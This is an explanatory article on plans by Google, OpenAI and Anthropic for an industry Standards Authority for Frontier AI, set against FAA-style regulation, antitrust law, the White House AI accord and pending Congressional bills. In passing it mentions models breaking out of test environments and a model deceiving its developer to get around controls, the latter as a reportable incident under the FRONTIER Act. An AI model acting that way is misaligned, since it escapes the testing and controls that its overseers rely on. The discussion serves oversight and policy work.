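Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for binding regulation by a government agency. Axios reports that he wants it modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with power to block unsafe AI models. The FAA must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can carry passengers in it, and can ground that type later. A similar AI agency would decide whether a developer could release a model that can take over a hospital's network.

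Hassabis also wants passing the tests to become compulsory, so the two plans differ mainly in who holds the authority. A private body can pay salaries closer to the industry's and can change its tests without formal rule-making. A public agency answers to elected politicians and must generally release records on request, whereas the federal freedom of information law does not cover FINRA.

An agency may still depend heavily on the companies it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and grounded the aircraft in March 2019 only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

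A government also needs a sound procedure for using its power. In June 2026 US officials froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, and neither side had established rules to follow. Hassabis called this a wake-up call. The episode supports his case for agreed tests, and also shows that the government could already stop a release without a new standards body.

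### How the companies came to plan their own authority

Hassabis published his essay on 14 July. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations.

That effort stalled when a draft executive order reportedly failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). A Chinese summary of the same reporting, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, links the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved.

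The companies have confirmed few details. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* had already reported, citing unnamed people, that the talks began before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for joint testing and auditing.

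The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* draws almost all its detail from anonymous sources. It reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would go ahead with the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies had not announced a launch by early December. Some of their representatives reportedly still hope for a relationship with the government later.

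### What the authority would do

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists four reported tasks. SAFA would:

- support outside organisations that test models before release;
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents;
- define what the developers' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice;
- set qualifications for independent auditors.

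The third task could be the most useful early on. If two companies promise "rigorous testing" for hacking ability, but one gives its model 50 attempts at each task and the other gives it one, outsiders cannot compare their results. A common definition would fix the number of attempts and require both companies to publish it, which would also make a broken promise easier to prove.

The planners disagree about whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members of the working group think it lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. A second set of tests could catch problems CAISI misses. It could also let a developer quote whichever result it preferred, unless the two organisations agreed in advance on how to handle conflicting results.

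The working group has considered well-known people from both parties for the top posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as chair. 李 cautions that the group had not approached everyone on the list. Independent experts are hard to find, as two possible scientific advisers illustrate. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Beth Barnes runs METR, which assesses developers and might therefore want the auditor's qualification that SAFA would define. Both know the subject unusually well, so it may be sensible to keep them out of only the decisions where they have a conflict of interest.

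The industry already has a safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members share information about threats and publish guidance on safety practices. SAFA's planners want a body with more capacity to enforce standards and possibly to run tests. One sceptic who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worries about risk by creating another organisation. SAFA could answer that criticism by publishing a test result that one of its founders disliked.

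### Who gets to write the rules

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to AFP, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to large companies deciding what they are and who may take part.

A large AI company might welcome expensive compulsory tests even if they made nobody safer, because the cost would burden smaller rivals more. If the tests cost $20 million per model, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on testing one model, while a rival with $200 million would spend 10%.

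Hassabis's July design partly addressed these concerns by exempting weaker models and giving independent members most of the board seats. The body could also base its fees on revenue. But how well the exemption works depends on who sets the threshold, and no one has publicly committed to keeping the independent majority in SAFA. Large companies also have considerable influence in formal standards committees, but IEEE's ballot rules at least stop any one interest group from holding more than a third of the votes.

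Open-model developers could object more specifically that they might have no say over the tests. Hassabis wanted them on the board, but the reported plan leaves Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round of assessments. They would avoid the early costs, but would have to pass the tests once their models crossed the threshold. Some rules could also exclude open models by design, such as a requirement to withdraw a model within a day of discovering serious misuse.

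Leaving them out would also weaken the authority's effect on safety. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by roughly four to ten months, depending on the measure. If SAFA persuaded its members to hold back a model with a dangerous hacking ability, an open model outside the scheme might have the same ability within a year. The delay could still be useful, because hospitals could use the time to repair their systems.

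### When safety rules look like collusion

US antitrust law bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A shared test for hacking ability is fairly easy to defend, since each company still decides what to sell and when. An agreement to delay new models by six months is much riskier, because limiting supply is something cartels do. In his essay, Hassabis contemplates having the body coordinate such a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

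Members of the New York Stock Exchange faced a similar problem when an investor sued over the fixed commissions they charged. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled for the exchange because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise those rates, and antitrust liability would have interfered with that power. Federal oversight can therefore protect an industry body as well as restrain it. If SAFA launched without such oversight, it would lose the best argument for coordinating a slowdown lawfully.

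A 2004 US law also gives standards bodies limited antitrust protection. Courts must weigh the benefits of standards work against any harm to competition, and qualifying bodies that notify the government can avoid triple damages. To qualify, a body needs open participation, a balance of interests, an appeals procedure and consensus. IEEE built its procedure around these features. A body controlled by three companies would have trouble showing a balance of interests. Even if it qualified, the companies taking part would not get the same protection.

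An exemption from antitrust law would solve the legal problem, but companies could use it to protect prices or keep out rivals. A narrow exemption would be safer. For example, it could cover only delays that a public official had approved in writing, for a fixed period and for a stated danger, and bar companies from discussing prices or customers.

### What happens to a member that refuses

The reports mention no penalties, and Stan notes that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers. SAFA could expel a developer, but expulsion would not stop the developer from selling its models. Responsible Care's early members faced little penalty in practice, and they improved no faster than other chemical companies.

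SAFA could write stronger penalties into its membership contract. Each developer might deposit $500 million, which it would lose if it released a model against SAFA's advice. The contract could also require SAFA to publish every failed test within a week. A developer that went ahead with a release would then risk both its deposit and bad publicity. It is doubtful whether companies would sign such a contract, especially if a major rival could stay out.

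A developer's public claim to follow SAFA's standards may carry some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertises its compliance but secretly skips the tests would run a legal risk. A developer could avoid that risk by openly leaving the scheme and no longer claiming to comply.

INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, had the backing of a federal regulator that could close a plant when peer pressure failed. SAFA would have no such backing in the US.

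### Separating the money from the standard

Vinh Nguyen and colleagues think that a body modelled on FINRA could work and that its success depends on design choices the founders have yet to make. Nguyen was chief AI officer at the NSA, and his co-author Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST.

Nguyen and colleagues worry mainly about the body's dependence on company money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid agencies to rate them, and too many of the ratings proved generous. FINRA tries to address this kind of conflict by having more public governors than industry representatives on its board. Nguyen and colleagues consider that insufficient because public members can also develop conflicts of interest.

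They propose splitting the work three ways. Only funders outside the AI industry would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Companies would fund shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons. Institutions with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations, for example by combining the security expertise of RAND, a research organisation, with the civil-rights expertise of the Center for Democracy & Technology.

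This is stricter than both Hassabis's plan and IEEE's practice of letting employers pay their staff to help write standards. It guards well against a developer paying for an easy test, but someone else then has to pay the people who write the tests. A government can cut its grant, and few foundations could match what frontier developers pay their researchers. The best protection would probably be several years of funding that no single donor could withdraw.

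Testers' access needs protection too. Developers now usually decide what outside testers may see, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. Nguyen and colleagues propose tying each company's funding to several years of guaranteed access, including access to models it uses only internally. A developer could not then keep funding the body while quietly shutting out its testers. The guaranteed access would also cover the breakouts from test environments that a 30-day review misses.

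A body that tested every frontier model would hold information valuable to spies and criminals. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend three levels of disclosure, which the body should agree on before it has its first sensitive result. For the model that could take over a hospital's network, the public might learn that it failed the hacking test, the developer would see which safeguards failed, and cleared officials would receive the method of attack. Without these levels, secrecy tends to extend to less sensitive information, and even the fact that the model failed might stay private.

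Nguyen and colleagues also want certificates to cover a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, not a single version of a model. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a developer could then pass with a lax limit, so the body would still need to publish test results alongside the certificate. Nguyen and colleagues want the body to describe its early results as provisional.

Foreign governments have less reason to trust an American industry body, and Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allies and public-interest groups. Britain already hopes to use its G20 presidency to build a coalition of countries on AI regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August, but he remains chair of Google DeepMind and has said he will spend more time on policy.

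### Auditors by 31 December

While SAFA was still a plan, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate accord with President Trump on 29 September. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed the executive order, signed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it has no legal force, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. The accord also leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test.

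The companies added dates in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
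| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline to finish. The last commitment is also weakly worded, since the companies only "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

SAFA is supposed to set qualifications for auditors, but the companies have promised to hire theirs by the end of December, possibly before SAFA exists. Each will therefore choose an auditor without a common standard for the auditor's skills, independence or methods. One company could meet the deadline by hiring specialists to attack its models for three months, and another by hiring an accounting firm to read its policies for three weeks.

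The accord shows that political pressure can work faster than a committee. The companies went from a one-page promise to dated commitments in just over two months. The accord's weakness is that the government has not said what it would do if a company missed a date.

### What a law would add

Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would fill this gap. A Senate draft from September included a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By early December three more detailed proposals were on the table. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they divide the work differently:

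- The **FRONTIER Act** relies on independent organisations to verify developers' safety work and has no binding federal safety standards.
- The **MONITOR Act** also uses independent verifiers, but a developer would need a licence before releasing an advanced model.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any internal or external use. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government.

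The FRONTIER Act is closest to what SAFA might do, but it adds a public official. In the July version, as described in *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), a new under secretary would license the verifiers and receive reports of serious incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if no one has yet been harmed. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, adds that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident and that a federal watchdog would check each year whether auditors remained independent of the industry. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend a model, including one in internal use.

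The July bill covered only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Officials can apply such a threshold before training finishes, but it misses a model that reaches the same ability with better methods and less computing. Hassabis's benchmark thresholds would catch that model, though only after somebody had built and tested it, so a law could sensibly use both kinds of threshold.

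The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models grow in capability, or require a set level of human oversight over AI research. Because a public official would impose the slowdown, the companies would not have to agree on one among themselves, which largely removes the antitrust problem. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. A hospital could then recover its losses from the developer, which raises the developer's benefit *b* from preventing the attack.

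The table compares IEEE with SAFA and with a regulator along the lines of the SAFE AI draft.

| | IEEE | Planned SAFA | Public regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Anyone interested can attend; voters register and pay | Undecided; Meta and many open-model developers expected to be outside at first | No membership; the law decides which developers it covers |
| Who pays | Participants and their employers, plus sales of standards | Not announced; Hassabis proposed mostly industry money | Mainly taxpayers, unless Congress charges developers |
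| Access to models | None by right | By agreement with each developer | Guaranteed by law, before internal use |
| Speed | About five years for a typical 7000-series standard | Untested; Hassabis suggested quarterly updates to tests | Emergency orders almost at once, most other powers after 18 months |
| Public record | Published standards; voters' affiliations on request | Undecided | Subject to public-records law, with exceptions for secrets |
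| Penalties | None | None announced | Blocked releases and liability for harm |

The regulator has the clearest advantage in access and penalties, while SAFA could start sooner. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in June 2027, most of its measures would not begin until December 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem.

The SAFE AI draft is far from certain to pass. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and the draft has one Republican sponsor, but Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). OpenAI has endorsed a plan for compulsory independent audits, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports, so at least one developer would accept some legal duties.

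In the meantime, SAFA could prepare tests, train evaluators and learn which kinds of access the evaluators need. A later law could adopt whatever worked, much as states adopted the boiler code that engineers wrote. Legislators would have to check the tests first, because the companies that must pass them would have helped choose them.
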